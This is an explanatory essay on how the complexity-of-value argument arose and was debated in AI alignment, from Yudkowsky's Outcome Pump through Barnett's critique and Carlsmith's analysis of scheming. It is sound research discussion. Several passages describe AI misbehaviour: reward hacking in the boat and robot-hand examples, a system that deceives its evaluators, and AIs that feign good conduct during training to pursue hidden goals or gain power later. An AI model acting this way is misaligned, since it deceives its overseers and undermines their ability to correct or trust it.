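# How alignment courses and textbooks present the complexity-of-value argument

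## What is the complexity-of-value argument?

The complexity-of-value argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the ends people intend, starts from the premise that human values have no short description. People care about happiness, but also about truth, freedom, friendship, novelty and many other things, and no simple rule generates the full list. Proponents infer that a very powerful AI with a simple goal would bring about a future that people would find bad or worthless, however reasonable the goal had sounded to its designers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the argument in essays from 2007 onwards. Introductory alignment courses and textbooks differ widely in how they use it.

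### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) contains the best-known illustration of the argument, which doesn't involve AI. It describes a device called the Outcome Pump, containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin, specifies heads and flips the coin, the user will see heads. The user can also set a "future function", which gives each outcome its own probability of a reset. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance, even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The pump has no mind and takes no instructions in English. It only makes futures with a lower chance of a reset more likely, within the laws of physics.

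A fire has trapped the user's elderly mother in a building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The user holds up a photograph so that the pump's scanners can pick out her body, and sets the function so that the chance of a reset falls as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes, throwing her body high into the air and rapidly away from where the centre of the building used to be. This outcome scores very well on the function because the function measures only her distance from the centre.

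Suppose the user adds a patch that makes a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. The mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could add more patches, requiring that the walls not crumble, or that the pump not wait until the fire burns out and a rescue worker carries out the body, but Yudkowsky's point is that the list has no natural end. People don't have a stored rule against blowing up buildings with their mothers inside. A person foresees that their mother would die and rejects the plan for that reason. The prohibition is one output of a much larger faculty of judgment, and someone who writes prohibitions one at a time is trying to copy that faculty by listing its verdict on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky compared this to teaching a machine arithmetic by entering the sums individually.

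People also fail to foresee bad solutions, because plans they would find repugnant do not occur to them. Yudkowsky gives an example from biology, where some early theorists expected that selection in favour of small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

One might answer that the user simply made the wrong wish, and should have asked for the mother to live. But the user also wants her unburnt, and not traumatised. A rescue by a purple monster is worse than a rescue by a fireman, though better than death. The family dog's life would be an acceptable price; a stranger's would not. Each such question has some sort of answer, and the earlier answers do not supply it. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."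 He did not think that morality infinite. A brain is finite, so some finite description captures every judgment it would make, and his claim is only that the description is long. (In 2024 he added a note insisting that the essay had never been about what an AI could understand, a distinction that Rob Bensinger's 2013 post "The genie knows, but doesn't care" had also drawn.)

The story shows that one crude function fails and that the obvious repair fails too. Its conclusion, that every short function fails, needs further premises.

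### Three claims and a companion thesis

*Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, separates those premises into three. The first, intrinsic complexity, is that whether outcomes are good depends on many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The second, incompressibility, is that attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail, and that no short instruction happens to produce good outcomes either. The third, fragility, is that a description of human values with a small part missing can lead to outcomes with almost no value.

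The main evidence for intrinsic complexity is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, just distribution, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. One objection is that some of these are means to the rest, so that people want freedom, say, because it makes them happy. Arbital answers that an optimiser of happiness that could change the world only a little might well increase freedom, but a powerful one would find better means. It would end up with a great number of brains set to maximum happiness, and freedom would play no part. A proposed reduction of one good to another therefore has to hold under strong optimisation, and it is not enough that a bit more of one usually brings a bit more of the other.

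This is persuasive to anyone who is repelled by the brains, but a committed hedonist is not. The article concedes that nobody can establish the thesis definitively without first settling what makes a value judgment correct. The length of Frankena's list also doesn't show how long a program would have to be. The list fits in a paragraph because its readers already know what "love" and "beauty" mean. The thesis is that these words would need long definitions for a machine that started with no knowledge.

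The thesis covers only goals that someone writes out in full, with no further reference to human beings. It doesn't rule out what the article calls "meta" solutions, such as an AI that learns values from human data, asks when an instruction is ambiguous, or works out what people would want if they knew more. These solutions might be quite short, since humans supply the content. The article also sets aside a tiny program that reruns whole evolutionary histories until one of them yields creatures like us. That program would be a short specification of human value, but it would need far too much computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way, so the thesis claims only that no usable direct specification is short.

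One reader objected in a comment on the article that this hardly affects policy, because indirect methods are necessary anyway. Even if everyone were sure they wanted only diamonds, the reader argued, nobody would be ready in the near future to commit irrevocably to a particular formula for "diamond". The reply was that complexity matters even for modest tasks. If it is hard to get an AI to paint every car pink without also filling the galaxies with pink cars, limiting one's ambitions does not avoid the problem.

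Complexity of value is a cause for alarm only if intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, and the orthogonality thesis holds that it doesn't. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal, and in the strong version such an agent need be no more complicated or defective than the goal itself requires. In the supporting thought experiment, aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without special difficulty, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason about them just as well. The thesis implies that a nice AI is possible, but also that a failed attempt to build one will not become nice on its own.

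Orthogonality is compatible with alignment being easy. If goodness could be specified in five lines of code, developers could write them. The intrinsic complexity and incompressibility of human values together rule out such a short program, and their fragility rules out a rough approximation. The conclusion is that value specification, the problem of producing a usable function or objective that separates good outcomes from bad ones, takes a great deal of work to solve. Concluding that an AI would be dangerous requires the further assumption that it is powerful enough to get whatever it aims at.

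### What the counting argument proves

"Complexity" here means Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, since one can always add a translator to the front of the program. To apply the idea to values, one treats them as a function that ranks outcomes and measures the length of the shortest program that computes that function.

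In support of incompressibility, Arbital appeals to the fact that most strings cannot be shortened much. The proof is a matter of counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by at least k bits, one needs a program of at most n − k bits, and the number of such programs, counting the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−k+1) of the 2^n strings of n bits can be shortened by at least k bits. That is a share below 2^(1−k). For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 2,047 programs of 10 bits or fewer, so fewer than 1 in 512 of these strings can be shortened by at least 10 bits.

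The article gives the example that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. That is true but very loose. Saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits, so the bound is 2^(−79), or about one string in 600 billion trillion. Compression to ten bytes is far rarer still.

None of this shows whether human values are compressible. The theorem concerns the proportion of *all* strings, so it applies to a string picked at random. Human values came from evolution and culture, not from a random draw, and strings produced by an orderly process often compress very well. The first million digits of pi look patternless, yet a short program prints them. Before Newton, an astronomer applying the same reasoning to tables of planetary positions would have concluded that no short law lay behind them. Measurement can't settle the question either, because no general procedure computes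 the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string. Finding a short theory of value would refute the thesis, while the failure to find one is evidence for it but not proof.

Arbital acknowledges that it has no central demonstration that every proposed simplification must fail, only a strong prior expectation that they will and a record of disappointing attempts. These include Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction of it to the increasing compression of sensory information. The counting argument places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a simple formula. But a formula supported by reasons is not a random guess, so one has to examine those reasons.

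A better argument in the same article compares values with the pursuit of truth. Truth-seeking has something like a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. That is why natural selection, working on problems such as finding fruit and recognising poisonous snakes, produced minds that could later discover general relativity. If values had such a core, an AI that handled a varied set of moral problems well would probably handle new ones too. The thesis is that they have none, so good conduct on three kinds of problem gives little assurance about a fourth. On this view, surprisingly good moral answers from an AI should arouse suspicion, because the AI would more probably have learned to say whatever earns its programmers' trust. The case for the thesis depends more on this empirical conjecture about how learning generalises than on the theorem.

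### Is value fragile?

Fragility is the claim that getting most of a description of value right is not enough, which is why the description's length is an obstacle. Arbital illustrates this with a 1,000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness. An AI working from only 950 of those bytes might achieve 0% of the available value rather than 95%, because the missing 50 bytes might be the part requiring that somebody be conscious to experience the happiness. The same worry applies to AIs that learn values from examples, because the examples may never include a case where those 50 bytes make a difference.

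Yudkowsky set out the idea in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". He asked readers to imagine a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, and spends eternity replaying a single optimal experience. Another mind wants the feelings of discovery and love but does not care whether the discoveries or the love are real. A third makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible. He was answering people who welcome a future of alien minds with alien purposes. He wrote that he would be fine with such a future, but that minds that do not inherit human values would mostly produce something dull. Readers objected at the time that this assumes a single AI wins outright, and that competing minds would have to keep something like curiosity.

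The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a formal argument behind these examples in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). The closest he found comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. The "extremal" version compares a true measure of value with a slightly wrong one. The two are correlated over familiar outcomes, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the correlation breaks down. An outcome's having the highest possible score on the wrong measure is then no evidence of its true value, so you should expect it to be worth as much as a randomly chosen arrangement of matter, which is about nothing. To illustrate this, Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison to train lines around San Francisco that share a track for many stops and then end in different cities.

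Carlsmith objects that this is not an airtight argument for the view that a goal must be exactly right to survive extreme optimisation, because it assumes that the correlation breaks without explaining when or why. Yudkowsky's examples don't explain this either. Each removes an entire dimension of value, which makes them rather special cases of "slightly different", as the researcher Katja Grace has pointed out. The argument may also prove too much. Nothing in it is specific to machines, so it would also imply that a future optimised by one human would be bad by another's values. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with endless repetition of the best experience, and if small differences are fatal, those friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as a paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith expects that a great many humans would create futures far better than one full of paperclips. The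 post *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* likewise calls for a formal account of the conditions under which fragility holds.

The best reply defends only the narrower claim that some single omissions would destroy all value. Yudkowsky made this claim in 2009, and expressly did not claim that every omission would do so. The narrower claim can be supported without appealing to random points in a large space. If consciousness uses computing power and adds nothing to the score, optimisation favours doing without it. The same applies to anything else that uses resources and that the specification leaves out. Designers do not know beforehand which omissions would be fatal.

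This seems right for goods that the specification leaves out entirely and that compete with the stated goal for resources. It is much weaker against a specification that includes everything people care about but gets the weights somewhat wrong, or against a goal that a modest share of resources would satisfy. How exact a specification must be therefore depends on what kind of error its designers are likely to make and on how hard the system optimises. The thought experiments and the counting theorem don't address these factors.

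MIRI's favourite analogy compares describing human value to dialling a telephone number. According to *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), dialling nine digits out of ten correctly does not connect you to somebody who is 90% similar to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The analogy assumes that a nearly correct description of value would likewise not give a nearly correct result, which is the point in dispute. Telephone companies assign numbers without regard to likeness between subscribers, but in many other domains near neighbours do resemble each other. For example, the blog post *Counting arguments and AI* notes that the proteins for perceiving red and green are about 96% similar, and both work.

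### From essays to a research programme

Yudkowsky brought the argument to an academic venue in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a short paper in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. "Friendly AI" was his term for a self-improving AI whose creation turns out well. He observed that people who first hear of the problem of building one tend either to propose a simple design they think is enough or to reject the whole idea of constraining such a system. He thought the problem could be solved, but not simply, and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as the starting point for further reflection.

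In a longer version of the paper, Yudkowsky criticised a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. He predicted that such a machine would fill its surroundings with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard's defenders regard this as a caricature of the proposal. The dispute concerned a goal that a machine learns from data, so the argument already covered more than hand-written rules.

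Two years later MIRI placed complexity and fragility among five theses that summed up its view of AI. The others were orthogonality, the intelligence explosion (an AI that improves itself very rapidly) and the claim that most final goals lead an agent to seek similar resources. MIRI drew two lemmas from these. The first was that programmers should build an AI that works out what is right by modelling and idealising human judgment, rather than install a grab-bag of good-sounding ideas. The second was the "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness", which says that a Friendly AI is possible but getting its goals right takes a lot of extra work and cleverness. MIRI was the argument's main institutional sponsor, but even at the height of the argument's influence it thought that describing human values was probably a less important part of the difficulty than keeping an AI's goals unchanged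 while it rewrites itself a billion times.

### Terms that the courses use

Introductory courses usually approach the topic through terms from machine learning. The most familiar is specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a training reward, people also call this reward hacking. The standard example is a program that learned to steer a boat in the video game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, but it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and colleagues, who had collected around 60 such cases, warn that a strong learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would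 miss, so accurate specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

The boat example resembles the Outcome Pump, but it is not evidence that human values are complex, because "Finish the race as fast as you can" is a short instruction and the designers could have rewarded exactly that. Specification gaming can happen with any badly chosen objective, simple or complex. The complexity-of-value argument is the further claim that no short objective is a good choice for human values as a whole.

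Researchers divide alignment into outer alignment, which is choosing the right training objective, and inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to pursue it. Inner alignment is a separate problem because training adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and several different goals may score equally well on the training examples. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right, often straight past it. The agent had been rewarded for getting the coin throughout training, so the fault lay in what it had learned.

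Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on an objective that nobody has written down. People compare pairs of the model's outputs and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. This is useful because people can often recognise a good result more easily than they can define one, but the learned reward can still be wrong. In an early experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object.

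## What did language models change about the argument?

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could read a story like the one about the Outcome Pump and explain why blowing up the building was a bad way to rescue someone inside. Some readers thought this refuted Yudkowsky. They argued that his essays had warned of a difficulty that didn't exist, since an AI could pick up common sense about wishes so easily. MIRI's researchers answered that they had never expected AIs to lack common sense. Much of the disagreement came from confusing three questions: whether an AI understands human values, whether people have a usable specification of them, and whether the AI is motivated by them.

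### Understanding, specification and motivation

An AI understands human values if it can predict what people would approve of, regret or refuse. Such an AI can correctly say whether the owner of the Outcome Pump wants their mother alive or merely far away. Understanding in this sense is part of the AI's model of the world.

Solving the value specification problem gives people a usable specification, meaning a function that they can consult or build into a machine. An AI that understands human values does not automatically supply this function, because it might lie about what it knows or stay silent.

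An AI is motivated by human values if they govern what it does. It could understand those values without being motivated by them, as a con artist understands his victims' wishes very well but isn't moved by them. Specifying the values isn't enough either, since a firm's staff can ignore an excellent written code of ethics. Specification also isn't necessary for motivation, since parents can bring up kind children without ever defining kindness.

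The complexity-of-value argument applies most directly to specification. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics is about whether it also applies to motivation.

### Barnett's case

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, is the most careful version of the criticism. The researcher Matthew Barnett agrees that nobody at MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand human values, and that MIRI had generally expected extra difficulty in making an AI care about them. But he says that MIRI also expected specification to be hard, and he cites several passages as evidence. Arbital listed complexity of value as a central foreseen difficulty of "value identification", its name for the specification problem. MIRI's Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task.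 In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about.

Barnett then cited GPT-4, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said. He cared most that its judgments were legible, meaning that anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and read the reply. He expected that people would soon be able to ask such questions of models that also handled images and other media, and to use the answers as a "human value function" about as reliable as an ordinary person. This would not make any AI care about human values, but it would supply a function for an AI to care about. He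 concluded that specifying human values had turned out to be easier than MIRI had portrayed it, and that MIRI should therefore lower its estimate of how hard alignment is as a whole.

He also anticipated the reply that human-level moral judgment isn't good enough. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay refers to a finite description covering all the judgments "you would make", and an ordinary brain already contains those judgments. Yudkowsky later wrote that he was asking only for an AI that would almost certainly not disassemble everyone, not for perfect alignment.

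None of this makes complexity of value false. Barnett thinks the argument shows that an AI must learn human values because programmers can't write them out by hand, which rules out only very naive approaches. MIRI had made a similar point in its 2017 research agenda, that directly programming a rule to identify pictures of cats is implausibly difficult but a system can learn to do it. So on Barnett's reading, the argument is correct, but you can no longer learn much from it about how hard alignment is. He guesses that MIRI worried as much as it did because it expected AIs to master language only just before they surpassed humans in general ability, too late for that mastery to be useful. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AIs to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

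The historical part of this case is strong. The step from good answers to a nearly solved specification problem is weaker, because Barnett's own definition requires a function that is safe to optimise. Sensible replies to people's questions are evidence that a function is safe to consult, but by Goodhart's law a learned judge can still go wrong under strong optimisation, just as a hand-written formula can. An average person asked to rate a superintelligence's plans could go wrong in the same way. GPT-4's performance is therefore good evidence that specification is easier for systems that carry out limited tasks, but much weaker evidence about systems that optimise one objective as far as possible.

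A year later, Barnett stood by the post's content but regretted framing it as a reply to MIRI. In a simpler restatement, he says that around 2015 many people on LessWrong imagined that a general AI would receive a specific goal and pursue it rigidly to an extreme nobody intended. This picture fits language models badly, because they usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

### The replies

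Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. The complexity of wishes mattered to him because the wishes have to get into the AI's *preferences*. He thought getting anything into them was unreliable, and that getting in something large and intricate was harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. A working machine might well contain them, but friction in the bearings is not the main obstacle to building one.

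Barnett objected that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. Another commenter summarized the remaining disagreement in terms that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. In this summary, Yudkowsky thinks that a complex goal is a small target, so an AI will not come to care about it by chance. Barnett thinks that a very short message can now point to roughly human values, because one line of code can call GPT and ask it what is good. Someone on MIRI's side replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short program, and nobody thinks that it solves alignment. A critic answered that a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks the context of the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that is deciding and can share its knowledge. That criticism is fair, but the telephone example still shows that a short program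 is not sufficient, because it specifies whom to ask without determining whether the system will follow the answer or look for ways to get one that suits its goals.

The commenter gallabytes shifted attention to the order in which AI systems gain abilities. Everyone agreed that a superintelligence would understand people, so the informative cases are the weaker systems that come first. A reader of the 2007 essay later framed the point as a reply to Yudkowsky. The reader argued that an AI has to understand human values before it can care about them, and that people had feared any AI able to understand them would already be able to kill everyone. Understanding came earlier than that, so developers can aim their training at that understanding.

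In the discussion of Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that it would be a small reason for optimism if language models ended up at the centre of AI, but that the opacity of deep learning was a huge reason for pessimism. He also would not want to put a model's predictions of what humans say about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would want the superintelligence to value things like corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction and shutdown, and he thought the training text lacked such concepts because humans do not have those values. Someone replied that the text does contain the concept of corrigibility, because people write about it.

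Bensinger argued that preferences should be harder to instil than beliefs because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs. A defect in reasoning that spoils a system's predictions in economics will probably spoil them in astrophysics too, so almost any training for competence tends to correct it. Indifference to human welfare need not spoil any predictions, so developers have to target preferences directly. On this account, the complexity of values multiplies a difficulty that would exist even if values were simple.

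The commenter 1a3orn objected that in machine learning the training signal also corrects bad conduct, because developers choose the signal. If half the examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as much as false beliefs. Bensinger responded with the example of an AI whose makers want it to maximise diamond. The AI instead acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to achieve it, perhaps because it has inferred what its programmers want. It makes diamonds throughout training, so nothing in training selects against its goal. Bensinger added that an AI with half of human values is under no special pressure to acquire the rest. 1a3orn disagreed, arguing that a model that has learned never to lie will be penalised whenever an example calls for an acceptable lie.

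1a3orn is right about any missing value that makes a difference in at least one example. That argument doesn't cover Bensinger's pi-calculator, which has a reason to behave well in every example, so its missing values never make a difference. How often training produces such systems is an empirical question that neither argument settles. VojtaKovarik, a commenter who sympathised with MIRI, granted that current models care about users' preferences, but questioned whether powerful models would do so *robustly*, meaning under far more optimisation and without also caring about other things. In the same discussion, Bensinger said that MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment. That omission helps explain why so many readers thought MIRI's examples were about specification.

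### Yudkowsky's note of May 2024

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his 2007 essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had once expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He pointed out that the essay's example is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, not about an AI. That complexity matters in a larger argument because it affects how much would have to be built into an AI's goals.

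In a long comment from the same year, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that perhaps a few tens of thousands of bits have to get into the part of a system that steers it. He used 13,333 as a stand-in and said that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would be approximately the same problem. The essay concerns the amount of work involved, and he insisted that it does not claim the work is difficult. It leaves open the possibility that people could do it by typing 13,333 yes-or-no answers. Arguments made elsewhere address the difficulty.

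The note is right about the story, since the Outcome Pump cannot misunderstand anybody, but it is less convincing about how people used the story. The essay discusses genies of greater and lesser intelligence, and one reviewer of Barnett's post found it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI. The note also doesn't address Barnett's argument, because he had never accused MIRI of expecting AIs to misunderstand people. His side responded that language models *carry out* what users intend, not just understand it. They do so imperfectly. One commenter cited a model that tended to produce rhymes when asked for a poem without them, though it may well have understood the request.

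The critics also asked Yudkowsky to name the level of capability at which the trouble should begin. They asked whether it would count against his theory if a model matched the top 1% of people on virtual tasks lasting months, and still let its operators shut it down or modify it. They also asked whether it would count if AI research led to shops selling strawberries identical down to their cells, with everyone still alive. The request is reasonable, because if the theory applies only above some unstated threshold, good behaviour below it can never be evidence against the theory, and bad behaviour shouldn't be evidence for it.

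The note narrows what a course can use the essay to support. The essay illustrates well how much a wish leaves out. A course that assigns it to show that an AI would misunderstand instructions is using it for a claim its author rejects. Showing that instilling values is hard requires a second argument.

### What the genie doesn't care about

MIRI's defenders often summarise their position with the title of Bensinger's 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Most of the essay is not about the scenario the title suggests, in which an AI understands an order and disobeys it.

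Bensinger was answering critics such as Richard Loosemore, who argued that an AI confused enough to treat "maximise human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused to become powerful. Bensinger replied that the AI gets its goal before it can understand human values. Programmers first write a "seed", a modest AI that improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence. They have to give the seed its goal at the start, when they can't state human values precisely themselves. The seed keeps that goal as it improves. The superintelligence understands exactly what its makers meant, but it has no reason to adopt that as its goal, because doing so would not serve the goal it already has.

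Bensinger argues that the programmers can't simply tell the seed AI to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what that involves. They would have to write that instruction in code too, and a small error in their criteria for "friendly" would lead the AI to a different goal. A superintelligence could tell them what to write, but it won't exist yet when they have to write it.

As Barnett emphasises, this genie cares a great deal about the objective it was given. It is indifferent only to what its makers meant by it. The makers specified the wrong objective, and a correct one would have prevented the failure.

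Inner alignment can fail even when the objective is correct. A system rewarded for exactly the right behaviour may learn a different goal, such as gaining approval or computing digits of pi, and behave well for as long as doing so helps achieve that goal.

People now use "motivation problem" for both failures, and "knows but doesn't care" fits both, but language models bear on them differently. Bensinger's timing argument assumes that developers must fix an AI's goals before it understands ordinary language. A language model learns from human text first, and developers shape its conduct afterwards, when it already has a fair idea of what "helpful" or "honest" means. Bensinger had considered getting an AI to understand instructions first and then telling it to satisfy people's preferences. He doubted that this was easier, because meaning might turn out to be ten thousand unrelated problems,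 or harder to capture than ethics. With language models, getting an AI to understand instructions has proved easier than he expected.

Language models do much less to rule out the possibility that training instils the wrong goal. Bensinger's essay also touches on this, warning that even an AI that understands its instructions may have dangerous leeway in how it carries them out. He also wrote that it is easier to reward a machine for getting smarter than for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas, an early form of his later remark about reality biting back.

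### When a long description becomes short

Conditional complexity gives a more exact way to state what language models changed. Let K(V) be the Kolmogorov complexity of human values, which is the length of the shortest program that computes them. The conditional complexity K(V | M) is the length of the shortest such program when it can call a model M whose own length isn't counted. K(V | M) can be much smaller than K(V), just as a shelf mark is enough to identify a million-character novel in a library that holds a copy.

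The two quantities are related by

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V | M) + c,

where c is a small constant for the code that joins the parts. A model trained on human text can be enormous, so K(V | M) may be tiny while K(V) is very large. GPT-4 therefore didn't refute the claim that human values have no short description. It took a huge model and a vast amount of human writing to get those sensible answers, which is roughly what a believer in complex values would expect. What changed is that developers no longer start from nothing. Arbital had allowed for this when it said that indirect specifications might be short because humans supply the content.

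Philosophers and researchers have applied the same idea to an AI's goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training will produce AIs that behave well only in order to gain power later. One argument that it will is that training favours simple solutions, and some selfish goal is probably simpler than human values, which are complicated. In the section *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith replies that every candidate AI will have to represent concepts like honesty anyway, because it needs them to understand its situation. Only the extra complexity of using such a concept as a goal is relevant, and he thinks this is extremely small.

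He gives two rough calculations. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept gets a million parameters, and leaving honesty out of the model's goal would save about a millionth of the parameters. But the model has to store the concept anyway, so the goal needs only a pointer to it. If the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, a 50-bit label is enough to identify each one. At one parameter per bit, the pointer takes 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

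Fifty bits is below Yudkowsky's range, but it is not negligible. A process that picked a concept at random would hit the intended one about once in a million billion attempts, so something in the training has to select it. Fifty well-chosen yes-or-no answers could do this in principle, but answers can only rule out goals that would have led to different behaviour. If "do what is good" and "do what the raters will like" agree on every example, both remain possible however many answers are given.

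One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post objected that even if a model can point to human values simply, it may be able to point to something else more simply. What matters is how complex the desired goal is *relative to* the undesired goals, given the model's knowledge of the world. Carlsmith imagines a database with the intended goal at location 12,634 and a goal that would lead to scheming at location 40. A preference for simplicity would favour the second goal, whose address is shorter. He thinks the difference in simplicity is probably tiny, and he distrusts the picture of pointers and databases anyway. He also notes that a very strong preference for simplicity would have odd implications. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, an AI trained entirely on collecting gold coins should end up with the hydrogen goal. And if training makes some goals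 easier to adopt by making them salient, it should also do this for the goal that developers are rewarding.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues are less optimistic in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They also measure complexity given a good world model, but they argue that "satisfy human preferences" remains quite complex because it has to specify how to compute those preferences from basic facts about reality. An AI that only needs to learn *that* it should satisfy human preferences has an easier task, but it may still need many bits to locate those preferences in its world model. They consider predicting text a relatively simple goal by comparison.

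The disagreement with Carlsmith depends partly on what one takes as given. If M is a perfect physical description of the world, the program has to be long, because it must pick out what people want from the positions of particles. If M is a model of human language that already has a concept labelled "what people want", the program is short. But that concept came from what people wrote, and it may not match what they would want on reflection or in situations that no one has written about. The doubt is now about whether the short program picks out human values or something that resembles them in ordinary cases.

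### Do human-like concepts bring human-like motives?

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training an AI to natural selection, which rewarded humans for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith, in an essay on their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that language models differ in an important way. Humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness until recently, so selection could not have made them want it, whereas a language model learns very early what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty mean. He grants that a model could understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but thinks that learning them early makes them more likely to shape its motivations.

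He adds that developers have got fairly decent behaviour from quite basic methods such as RLHF, and that this behaviour carries over reasonably well to situations somewhat unlike those in training. He complains that pessimists often count a chatbot's misconduct as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't count the lack of more such incidents as a sign that it is easy.

The problem with this argument is that human text supplies every human concept, including deceit, flattery and revenge. A concept's early availability doesn't explain why training would select it over the others, and a model that wants to please its raters is also using a human concept. Carlsmith's contrast with evolution is still good evidence against one reason for pessimism, the claim that training *cannot* aim at human values because the system doesn't represent them. The contrast makes human-like motives more likely, but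 nobody has measured by how much.

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would turn out to be strange if we understood them. He takes some comfort from image classifiers, which are reliable enough to be useful even though they make errors no human would. He thinks an AI that follows instructions can likewise be quite odd and still be safe, but an AI that optimises the whole future according to its own values cannot. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to turn down opportunities for power.

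### Five labels for what a course does

Course authors who know this debate have several reasonable options, which are labeled in the table. The labels apply to a course's core material, meaning what it expects every student to read or watch. Optional reading doesn't change the label.

| Label | What the course does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Claims that human values have no short description, or that a small omission can ruin the outcome, and draws a conclusion about AI | If you delete the claim, does the course's case for why alignment is difficult lose a step? |
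| Absorbed | Teaches the same claim under another name, such as specification gaming | Does the explanation imply that *no* short objective would do for human values, or only that somebody chose a particular objective badly? Only the general claim counts. |
| Reframed | Places the difficulty in making an AI act on values that it already knows | Would the difficulty remain, as the course describes it, if people had a perfect specification? |
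| Superseded | Presents the argument as an earlier worry that later developments have answered | Does the course give a reason for setting the argument aside? Silence does not count. |
| Omitted | Contains neither the claim nor an equivalent | Does a search for the argument's names, and then for its content, find nothing? |

It is best to apply the test for "kept" first, because a course can talk about motivation and still keep the argument. A course that follows Yudkowsky's recent account would do this, since in that account values are harder to instil partly because their description is long. Different units of one course can also get different labels.

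Here is an invented passage of the kind that a course might contain:

Early writers feared that nobody could list everything people care about. Modern chatbots know enough about what we value to discuss ethics fluently, so the hard part now is getting a capable system to act on that knowledge when nobody is monitoring it.

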